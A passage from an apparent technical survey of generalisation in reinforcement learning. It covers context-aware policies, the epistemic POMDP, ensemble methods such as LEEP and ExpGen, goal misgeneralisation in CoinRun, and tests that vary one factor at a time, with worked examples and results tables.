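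Some policy will still have the highest average return, but it will be a compromise that depends on the training set. Suppose gravity is 1, friction varies evenly between 0.5 and 1 and is hidden from the agent, and the penalty is the squared error in the force. If the agent trains only at friction 0.6, the best force is 0.6. If it trains across the whole range, the best force is 0.75, which is wrong for almost every box. Irpan and Song concede that researchers often ignore the principle and get good results anyway, but they call this "more of an empirical bet" than a theoretical validation.

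The principle makes success possible but does not make it likely. The corridor with two lamps satisfies it in every possible world, because one list of turns is right in all eight contexts, but training in four of them cannot reveal the rest of the list. Malik and colleagues' Strong Proximity is a similar condition, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state.

When a benchmark breaks the principle, a designer can restore it by giving the policy more information. The direct way is to add the context to the observation, which makes the policy $\pi(a|s,c)$. Irpan and Song consider this impractical in general, though a simulator can supply the context during training. In 2017, Yu and colleagues trained a policy on the true physical parameters and a second model to estimate them from recent states and actions, then used the estimates in testing. The other way is to give the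 policy its own history, $\pi(a_t|s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)$. In 2018, Peng and colleagues trained a network with memory under randomised physics and found that its internal state encoded the physical parameters, although they had not trained it to estimate them.

### The cost of ignoring the context

Policies that ignore the context sometimes do well, even when the best action depends on it. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) proves two results that show when to expect this. The agent moves a fixed distance at each step and earns a reward of 1 when it enters a circle around a goal, which ends the episode. The context determines the goal's location, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by $\gamma$.

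Suppose there are $N$ possible goals, all equally far from the agent, and at least $d$ steps separate any two. A deterministic policy that cannot observe the context has to visit them one after another. Its average value, as a share of what a policy that heads straight for the right goal would earn, is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{Nd}}{1-\gamma^{d}}.$$

With four goals and $\gamma=0.99$, this share is 0.76 if the goals are 20 steps apart and 0.29 if they are 200 steps apart. It approaches one quarter as the distance grows. Memory would not help this agent, because all it learns on the way about the goal's location is that the circles it has already visited were wrong.

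If the goals are close enough that the centre of each circle lies inside all the others, a policy can head for a point that all the circles share. It then achieves at least $\gamma^\tau$ of the best possible value, where $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to travel one radius. For a radius of five steps, this lower bound is 95%, however many goals there are.

These results are about goals, whereas Beukman and colleagues were interested in physics, but the two can be equivalent. For example, a context that rotates the effect of every action poses the same problem as one that instead moves the goal around the starting point.

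One of their experiments shows both cases. The agent has to keep a number $x$ close to zero for 200 steps by choosing a control $a$, which changes $x$ at a rate of $c_0a$. The coefficient $c_0$ is the context, and a negative value reverses the control's effect. When all the coefficients in training and testing were positive, a policy that could not observe $c_0$ did only slightly worse than one that could. When half of them were negative, the policy that could not observe $c_0$ failed completely.

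Observing the context can also speed up learning, even when a policy can generalise without it. On CartPole with poles of different lengths, a policy that did not observe the length eventually generalised about as well as most policies that did. But it needed more than 600,000 training steps to average 400 points out of 500, while three of the four designs that used the context needed fewer than 100,000.

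### How a network can use the context

The usual way to give a network the context is to append it to the state as extra inputs. Beukman and colleagues argue that this blurs a useful distinction, since the state changes at every step while the context stays the same. Their alternative, the Decision Adapter, uses the context to change the network itself:

1. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads the context and outputs a set of weights.
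2. These weights define a small network, the adapter, which sits between two layers of the policy.
3. The adapter processes the features that the policy has computed from the state so far, and the policy adds the result to those features.
4. The remaining layers choose the action.

An ordinary algorithm trains all the components together. Because all contexts share one hypernetwork, experience in one context can improve the adapter's weights in others, including contexts the agent has never entered.

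For a harder version of the control task, Beukman and colleagues used the rate $c_0a+c_1a^2$, trained on 16 pairs of coefficients between −5 and 5, and tested on a grid of 441 pairs between −10 and 10. The highest possible score was 200. They compared four designs and averaged the results over 16 training runs:

| Design | How the context enters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Adapter | generates the weights of a small inserted network | 159 |
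| Concatenation | joins the state as extra inputs | 109 |
| cGate | multiplies the features computed from the state | 85 |
| FLAP | determines the weights of the last layer | 60 |

About three quarters of the test range lay outside the training range, so these averages mostly measure extrapolation. All four designs did well on the training pairs. The ranking may therefore reflect what each design assumes beyond its data more than how well it learns.

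A test with irrelevant context variables supports this reading. The researchers added up to 100 variables that had no effect on the physics, setting them to 1 in training and 0 in testing. On CartPole, concatenation and cGate lost much of their performance, while the Decision Adapter with 100 irrelevant variables did better than concatenation with 20. Because these variables never changed in training, the Decision Adapter's advantage must come from an inductive bias in its design. When the irrelevant variables were random and had the same distribution in training and testing, the designs differed much less.

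Accurate context matters too. On CartPole, the Decision Adapter lost its lead over a policy that ignored the context when Beukman and colleagues added random errors to the context, with a standard deviation equivalent to three metres of pole length. That is a large error for poles that were at most six metres long in training, but an agent in a new environment may have little to base an estimate on. Later work has often still assumed that the context is known. Chapman and colleagues, for example, let their agents observe it in their 2025 study. Both studies are open to Biedenkapp's 2026 objection that real contexts can change during an episode.

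### Uncertainty about what the agent can see

An agent can also be uncertain when nothing is hidden. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are.

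In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so the policy with the highest return goes straight to the enclosure on the map. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better strategy, although it was worse in every training zoo.

Learned invariance does not solve this problem. The map's relationship to the otters is the same in every zoo, so it is not a spurious feature, and a method that keeps whatever works in all training contexts would keep it. A better image encoder would help the robot read more maps, but until it can read 95% of them, the best policy for a new zoo will differ from the best policy in training.

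Ghosh and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and not from chance in the environment. They describe it as follows. Before training, the agent has a prior, which gives a probability to each environment $M$ that might be the real one. The training data $D$ rule out some candidates and make others more or less likely, which leaves the probabilities $P(M|D)$. Now imagine a game in which each episode begins by drawing one candidate from these probabilities. The candidate stays the same until the episode ends, and the agent sees the state but not which candidate it is in. This game is the epistemic POMDP. A policy's expected return in it is

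$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's return in candidate $M$. If the prior is right, this is also the policy's expected return in testing.

Each candidate is a whole contextual MDP. In the corridor, the candidates are the 16 worlds that remain after training, and the prior gives them equal weight. Because the epistemic POMDP depends on a prior, it is still subject to the dispute over which prior is justified. It adds an account of how to act once a prior is in place. This differs from the standard practice of finding the best policy for the training contexts and using it everywhere.

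### Guessing again after a mistake

Ghosh and colleagues tested this difference on photographs of clothing from ten categories. At the start of an episode, the agent sees one photograph and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and guesses again for the same photograph, up to 20 times.

A standard algorithm, deep Q-learning, learned a policy from 10,000 photographs. The policy always gave the same answer to the same photograph, so if its first guess about a new photograph was wrong, it repeated the mistake until time ran out. Two variants matched it in training and did better on new photographs. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from the most to the least likely.

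Two categories are enough to show why. Suppose that, for a new photograph, the first label is right with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. A memoryless policy, one that considers only the current observation, must choose the first label with the same probability $\pi_1$ on every attempt, and the second with probability $\pi_2=1-\pi_1$. If the first label is right, it will take $1/\pi_1$ attempts on average to find it. With no limit on the number of attempts, the average number of wrong guesses is

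$$0.8\left(\frac{1}{\pi_1}-1\right)+0.2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_2}-1\right).$$

This is smallest when the two probabilities are in proportion to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of two to one. The best memoryless policy therefore chooses the first label two thirds of the time:

| Policy | Wrong guesses if the first label is right | If the second label is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first label | 0 | never stops | unlimited |
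| Each label half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First label 2/3 of the time, second 1/3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| First label, then the second if it fails | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

A limit of 20 guesses would reduce the average in the first row to 4, still the worst of the four. With only one guess per photograph, as in ordinary classification, the first row would be the best choice. The need to hedge comes from acting repeatedly in the same unfamiliar situation.

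Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the best policy for new contexts generally uses memory, and that the best memoryless policy generally includes some randomness. In 2026, Keshari's agents did far better on new levels of miner when they sampled their actions, which fits the second point. Always taking the most likely action could leave an agent stuck repeating a mistake, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm that this happened.

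### When the best action is wrong in every candidate

A policy that is optimal in almost every candidate can be a poor choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the candidates and loses 199 in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of the candidates but averages −1 point per step across all of them. Choosing at random between acting and doing nothing averages −0.5, so always doing nothing is better than either policy. This example adds numbers to a construction by Ghosh and colleagues.

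Their next example is stranger. There are two equally likely candidates, A and B, and three actions:

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First switch | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Second switch | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The best memoryless policy always stays, although staying is not the best action in either candidate. Combining the best policies for A and B cannot produce this policy, because neither ever stays.

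The formal result covers only memoryless policies, and memory changes what is achievable in this example. An agent that remembers its rewards could try the first switch once, losing half a point on average, and then know which candidate it is in. It would earn 1 point per step from then on, so trying the switch is worthwhile in any episode of two or more steps. But an adaptive policy may also need actions that no fully informed agent would take. For example, a robot would have no reason to look through a window if it already knew where the otters were.

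Adding randomness everywhere is a poor substitute for either kind of policy. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns with a reward at either the far left or the far right, where a failed attempt returns the agent to the top. The best memoryless policy chooses its first turn by coin toss and then keeps turning the same way, so it succeeds half the time. If it also made a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later level, its success rate would fall to 19% in a tree of ten levels and 2% in a tree of thirty. This is an argument against the common training method of rewarding random behaviour equally in every state, because the agent should be random only where it is uncertain.

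### Why feedback breaks the tie

In the corridor, where each episode was a single turn, every policy averaged one half in unseen contexts. If the agent instead gets two tries in the same unseen context and earns 1 for each correct turn, some policies average more than others.

Compare a policy that always turns left with one that starts with left and switches if it earns nothing. The correct turn may be the same on both tries or may change between them:

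| Correct turn on the first and second try | Always left | Switch after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 2 | 2 |
| right, right | 0 | 1 |
| left, right | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 |

If the context is stable, only the first two rows are possible, so the fixed guess averages 1 and the policy that switches averages 1.5. If all four rows are equally likely, both average 1. The advantage of switching therefore depends on the assumption that whatever was true on the first try is still true on the second, which is already part of the definition of a context.

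Wolpert's theorem still holds. It covers only cases the learner has not seen, and after the first try the agent has seen this one. On the first try, every policy still averages one half. But a zero-shot test scores the whole episode, so a policy that has learned how to respond to its mistakes can do better than chance in new contexts, even if it learned nothing in training about which turn is right there.

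This also requires that the feedback be informative and that the agent survive its first mistake. Everitt and colleagues' robot would not get informative feedback, because its reward sensor is faulty. In CoinRun the first mistake is often fatal, so the agent has no chance to use what it has learned.

### LEEP, an ensemble that hedges

Nobody can list the candidate environments for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated them. Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains several policies on different samples of the training levels and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty:

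1. Draw four overlapping sets of levels at random from the 200 training levels.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO.
3. Combine the four policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, and rescale the results to add up to one.
4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.

If one policy turns left with probability 0.9 and another turns right with probability 0.8, these are the highest probabilities for each direction, and they rescale to 0.53 for left and 0.47 for right. The combined policy is then almost equally likely to turn either way. If all the policies turn left with probability 0.9, the combined policy does too.

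A theorem motivates the penalty. If $J_i(\pi_i)$ is the return of policy $i$ in its own approximate environment, the average return of the combined policy $\pi$ across all $n$ environments is at least

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i(\pi_i)-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)}\right].$$

Here $r_{max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each policy's action probabilities are from the combined policy's. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor multiplying the average disagreement is about 14,000 times $r_{max}$, while no return can exceed 100 times $r_{max}$. Even slight disagreement therefore makes the bound useless as a guarantee. Ghosh and colleagues say they were not looking for the tightest bound, and they set the penalty's weight by experiment.

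In 2021 they tested LEEP on four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps. It scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. The difference was clearest when they trained on only 50 levels of Maze, where PPO's test score fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble trained without the penalty improved on PPO in Maze but did not match LEEP, so the gain did not come only from having four policies.

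LEEP's policies are memoryless, so they cannot rule out an action on the grounds that it has just failed. They can still hedge by randomising their actions, like the policy that chooses its labels with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

### Exploring when the policies disagree

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, asked whether finding invariances could ever be enough for a policy to generalise. They imagined a version of Maze, a game in which a mouse has to find cheese, with the walls and goal hidden so that the agent sees only its own position. They argued that no observation could be more invariant and still let an agent learn to solve the maze. Yet an agent with memory could memorise the training mazes by bumping into walls until it recognised the maze, then following the route it had learned.

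With 128 training mazes, the agent solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. This shows that an agent can use memory to overfit as well as to adapt. It is weaker evidence against invariance itself, because hiding the walls removes information that the agent needs. A policy that ignored colours, located the walls and computed the shortest path would be invariant to appearance and would solve every maze. Such a policy exists, but training on 200 levels has not produced it.

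Their own method, ExpGen, relies on a policy trained only to explore. At each step, the policy receives a larger reward the more the current image differs from earlier images in the same episode. In Maze it learned to visit every reachable square and to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode. It also has a memory, so it can tell where it has been.

Exploration generalised better than seeking rewards. After training on 200 levels of Maze, the exploration policy's score on its own objective was 1.7% lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the score of a policy trained for the game's reward was 38.8% lower. The corresponding drops were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner. In a separate set of runs in the same paper, the drop for exploration in Maze was between 7.7% and 19.7%, depending on how the reward compared images, but still well below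 38.8%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the location of the game's reward is easy to memorise, and that a policy trained without that reward has less to memorise, but they leave the full explanation open.

In testing, ten policies trained for the game's reward each propose an action. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over for a short, random number of steps to try to reach a place where enough of the ten agree again. The number that must agree is 6 in Maze and 8 in Heist, but only 1 in StarPilot and four other games, so the exploration policy is never used in those five.

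These are average test scores from 2023, after training on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps. IDAAC is Raileanu and Fergus's method from 2021 for making representations ignore elapsed time:

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
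| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The invariance method made no difference in Maze but a very large difference in BigFish, where agents need to ignore colours. ExpGen showed nearly the opposite pattern, and combining the two methods gave a score at or near the best in the table for every game.

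The heist scores also affect the interpretation of Keshari's 2026 result, in which PPO agents did no better than chance on new levels. ExpGen solved 74% of new levels after training on the same number of levels, 200. Two hundred levels therefore contain enough information for an agent to do much better than chance, so the failure was due to PPO rather than the training set.

LEEP did badly outside the games on which its designers had tested it. Its scores were very low even on the training levels of StarPilot (5.3, against 29.0 for PPO), BossFight and Miner, so it had failed to learn these games. In Dodgeball, LEEP was slightly behind PPO after 25 million training steps but ahead after 50 million, at 4.6 to 3.7. LEEP beat ExpGen with PPO in Leaper, by 4.4 to 4.0 in Zisselman and colleagues' table, although they write that ExpGen beats LEEP on all games.

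ExpGen trains eleven networks where PPO trains one, but two comparisons suggest that the extra training does not explain its success. IDAAC, trained for 100 million steps on Maze and Jumper, stopped improving after about 25 million. On Maze, ExpGen's test score was 8.2 when the agent followed the exploration policy whenever its ten other policies disagreed, but 6.2 when it took a random action instead. Adding only memory to PPO did not help either, with a score of 5.4. The image of a training maze already contains everything the agent needs to recognise it, so an agent trained with PPO has little need to learn how to recover from a mistake.

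Exploration suits Maze and Heist because a wrong turn there only wastes time. Zisselman and colleagues warn that a single wrong action could be disastrous in other settings. They propose that the ensemble also estimate the value of each action, so that the agent can avoid those that all its members rate as dangerous. This protects the agent only if the estimates generalise to the new context.

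## Experiments that change one factor at a time

Agents failed on new levels of heist in Keshari's 2026 tests, but a new seed changes many things at once, so the scores can't identify which change caused the failure. To find the cause, an experimenter can change one factor and leave everything else as it was in training. If that factor never varied in training, the experiment tests Kirk and colleagues' first condition, that factors which differ in testing must also vary in training. If it varied over a limited range, comparing results inside and outside that range shows how much closeness to the training values matters.

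### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the 2018 paper that introduced CoinRun, states that with enough levels and training time, its algorithms learned a nearly optimal policy for all CoinRun levels. But the coin was at the far right in all of those levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 game levels for 200 million steps, always with a coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents in levels where the coin was at a random spot that the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently in several training runs with different random seeds.

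Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new context but appears to use them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

The training levels differed in their layouts, obstacles and enemies, which explains why the agents could cope with new ones. But the coin was always at the end, so no amount of training on such levels could distinguish "reach the coin" from "run right", as with the second lamp in the corridor.

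Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a set share of the levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of levels (2,000 in 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. The improvement is striking because an agent could ignore the coin and lose very little training reward. If it always ran right and hit half of the randomly placed coins by accident, it would lose only about 1%.

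Accidental hits also make the test scores hard to interpret. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for the coin. When the researchers watched the agent play, they saw it move right past the coin. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see coins, so they may not have ignored it completely.

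Rohin Shah and colleagues also replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying how far from the end of the level the coin could be placed. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. In terms of coin position, this is extrapolation, which Kirk and colleagues saw no reason to expect. It may have worked because "go to the coin" is a simple rule that applies at any position, so training needed only enough variation to favour that rule over "run right".

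In Maze, when the cheese always lay in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region in that corner during training, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the mouse did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

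### Which rule the agent learned

In the original CoinRun levels, the coin always lay beside a wall, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall rather than to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it.

PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different unintended rules from the same levels, even though the policy learns from the critic's estimates.

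The intended rule can be ambiguous. In another version of Maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between matching the shape and matching the colour. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The goal in training was always both yellow and a line, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

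In a fourth environment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

An agent that has memorised a series of moves might also end up in the wrong place, so Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether it is pursuing a goal. They compare two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that it takes:

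$$p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d).$$

$p_{agt}$ is the probability that an agent with goal $R$ would take this path, averaged over possible goals weighted by a prior $\eta$. $p_{dev}$ is averaged in the same way over policies $d$ that need not serve any goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{agt}$ is larger than $p_{dev}$ on average.

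The measure worked as intended in a simple grid world. For paths that led to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under $p_{agt}$ and 30 under $p_{dev}$ (lower means more probable). For paths that imitated an agent with one memorised route, the values were 72 and 69, so the measure classed these as failures of capability. The researchers constructed all of these paths themselves and concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. They did not use the measure to classify the CoinRun agents.

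### Obstacles and floors

The coin experiment involves a factor that an agent should notice but had no reason to notice. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) uses a task with one factor to ignore and another to respond to. A block that can only move right or jump must get over an obstacle by jumping at a specific distance from it. The height of the floor changes the whole image but not the right action, while the position of the obstacle determines when to jump.

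The task has 286 versions, one for each combination of 11 floor heights and 26 obstacle positions. Agarwal and colleagues trained an agent on 18 of them and tested it on the other 268. They chose the 18 in three ways. A "wide" grid spread them out so that most tests required interpolation, a "narrow" grid kept them close together to test extrapolation, and a third set was random. The agent learned by imitating optimal runs rather than by trial and error. Since each run contains only one jump, it saw 18 examples of jumping.

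To help the agent learn what to ignore, Agarwal and colleagues defined a distance between states in different contexts, the policy similarity metric. Two states are close if the best actions are the same in both, now and later:

$$d^*(x,y)=D(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y))+\gamma\,W(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot|x),P^{\pi^*}(\cdot|y)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures how much the best actions in $x$ and $y$ differ, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the states that follow, measured with $d^*$ itself. Suppose that in two versions of the task the block is five steps from the point where it must jump. The best actions match at every later step, so the distance is 0, however different the images look. Now suppose one block must jump immediately and the other must first move one step. Their best actions differ now and at the next step, and the distance is $1+\gamma$, or 1.99 with $\gamma=0.99$. (This assumes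 that the best action after a jump is to keep moving right.)

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this distance limits the damage from copying. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that, in each state $y$ of a new context, takes the best action from the closest state $\tilde x_y$ in an old one. If $TV$ is the total variation distance between two policies' action probabilities and $Y_t$ is the state that $\tilde\pi$ reaches after $t$ steps from $y$, then

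$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\geq0}\gamma^t\,TV(\tilde\pi(Y_t),\pi^*(Y_t))\right]\leq\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d^*(\tilde x_y,y).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the sum on the left cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.5. Finding the closest state also requires knowing the best policy for the new context, which would make copying unnecessary. In practice, the method therefore computes distances only between training contexts. It trains the network to give close states similar encodings and distant states different ones, in the hope that it will encode new images in the same way.

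These are the percentages of test tasks that each method solved, averaged over 100 runs:

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and a penalty on large weights | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random image filters | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random image filters with reward similarity | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random image filters with policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

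The random filters change colours and textures during training. With these filters and policy similarity combined, the agent solved 87% of tasks on the wide grid but only 52% on the narrow one, although both had the same number of training tasks. The tasks it solved on the narrow grid also lay close to the training tasks. These results directly support Kirk and colleagues' condition on nearness, but the researchers had chosen each method's settings by its performance on 54 unseen tasks from the wide grid, which may have raised the scores there.

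The fourth row of the table shows that a method can teach the wrong invariance. Reward similarity treats states as close if they lead to the same rewards. In this task it matched states that were equally far from the start, although the obstacles were in different places and the block had to jump at different times. The agent did worse with reward similarity than without it on every grid.

Random filters were the most effective single method in the original task, but they can also remove information that the agent needs. In another version of the task, the agent had to jump over red obstacles and hit green ones, and it trained on 18 tasks of each colour. The filters pushed the network to ignore colour, and agents that used them did badly on new red tasks. Agents trained with policy similarity did much better. Whether colour is safe to ignore depends on the task, and agents trained with policy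 similarity can learn this from the best actions in training.

That advantage depends on having good actions to compare. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in 2021 by computing the distances from policies that made deliberate mistakes. Generalisation was hardly affected when those policies took the wrong action 40% of the time, but it got worse when they acted completely at random. The agent still imitated optimal actions, so the result does not show how well the method would work with poor training runs.

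### Changing only what the agent sees

In the jumping task, moving the obstacle changes the problem the agent has to solve. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) wanted to isolate failures that come from appearance alone. They began with agents trained on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded for moving right. Maps of the parts of the image that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer, the scoreboard, and background objects such as clouds, all of which change as the character advances.

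An agent that could see only the scoreboard still learned to earn 5,000 points in training. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains were probably real, but they were small compared with the gap to 5,000, which suggests that the scoreboard can explain only part of the failure to generalise.

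Song and colleagues kept the physics and rewards fixed and changed only the observation. In each level $\theta$, the agent saw the state $s$ encoded twice, as $W_cs$ and $W_\theta s$. The matrix $W_c$ was the same in all levels, while $W_\theta$ changed. By default, $W_cs$ had 100 numbers and $W_\theta s$ had 1,000.

In the simplest version, the best action is $Ps$ for some fixed matrix $P$. An agent that trains on a single level can recover the state from either encoding, so it can earn the maximum reward with any mixture of the two:

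$$\alpha PW_c^\top(W_cs)+(1-\alpha)PW_\theta^\top(W_\theta s)=Ps.$$

In a new level, the second term decodes the state with the wrong matrix. Only $\alpha=1$ avoids this error, but nothing in the training level favours that value. For a one-step version, Song and colleagues prove that the usual training method, gradient descent from a random start, cannot remove the unwanted term. In longer tasks, they found that the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, so four times as many inputs would double the gap.

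Adding linear layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though a deeper linear policy can represent only what a single layer can. The measured improvement must therefore have come from an inductive bias, meaning that training led to some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

Song and colleagues also tested how well image networks could memorise. They hid the shared encoding and showed only the encoding that changed with the level. The smallest of three networks memorised 30 levels but not 50. A slightly larger one memorised 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise even 2. When both encodings were visible, the largest network did best on new levels and the smallest did worst. On CoinRun, many networks scored a perfect 10 on 100 training levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3 to 6.5. Training scores therefore gave no way to tell which of these networks would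 do better on new levels, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead one to expect.

Agarwal and colleagues used a similar control task, in which some inputs predicted the right action in training but not in testing. Every method they compared solved the two training environments, but most failed in new ones. One that failed was the 2020 method by Sonar and colleagues, which adapts invariant risk minimisation to reinforcement learning. Merging states whose policy distance was near zero gave almost the best possible result. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model suggests a possible reason the invariance method failed, because in that model two training contexts can rule out only one changeable feature.

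### Physics inside and outside the training range

An agent can often ignore appearance, but mass and friction change what it should do. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varied two or three physical parameters in each of six simulated control tasks. Every task had a default version, a random version with values in a range around the default, and an extreme version with values just outside that range. For a pendulum, the default length and mass were both 1. The random version drew each from 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme version drew each from 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5.

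They trained most agents for 15,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000, counting how often they reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. These are average success rates across the six tasks, from five runs:

| Method | Trained and tested on default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
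| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

A2C and PPO are standard algorithms. EPOpt concentrates on the contexts where the agent does worst, and RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can adapt. Interpolation means training and testing on the random version of a task. Every method did worse at extrapolation than at interpolation, but the size of the drop varied widely between tasks. On CartPole, A2C succeeded in 100% of interpolation tests and 94% of extrapolation tests. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO succeeded in 40% of interpolation tests and 10% of extrapolation tests.

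Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one, so the drop is partly due to the design. The extrapolation score also combines the success rates from three tests into a geometric mean. Two tests train the agent on the default version, where no parameter varies, and test it on the random and extreme versions. The third trains it on the random version and tests it on the extreme one. An agent with success rates of 30%, 20% and 90% in these tests would score 38%, although it extrapolated very well from varied training. We therefore cannot tell from the averages alone whether an agent failed because a factor never varied in training or because the test value was too far from the training values.

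On most tasks, RL² failed to learn even the default version, so its low scores do not show that adapting is useless. On the pendulum, where RL² with A2C did learn, it succeeded in 99.8% of interpolation tests and scored 81.8% for extrapolation. It also had the advantage of a full practice episode in the same context, which it could remember during the scored one.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how performance fell as the physics moved gradually away from the default. One of their tasks was Walker2d, a two-legged robot, for which they varied mass, wind, friction and gravity. They trained 12 policies with PPO in each condition and tested each in 20 episodes. The spread in this table sets how widely the parameters varied around their default values:

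| Spread in testing | Average return after training on default physics | After training with a spread of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,725 | 3,418 |
| 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

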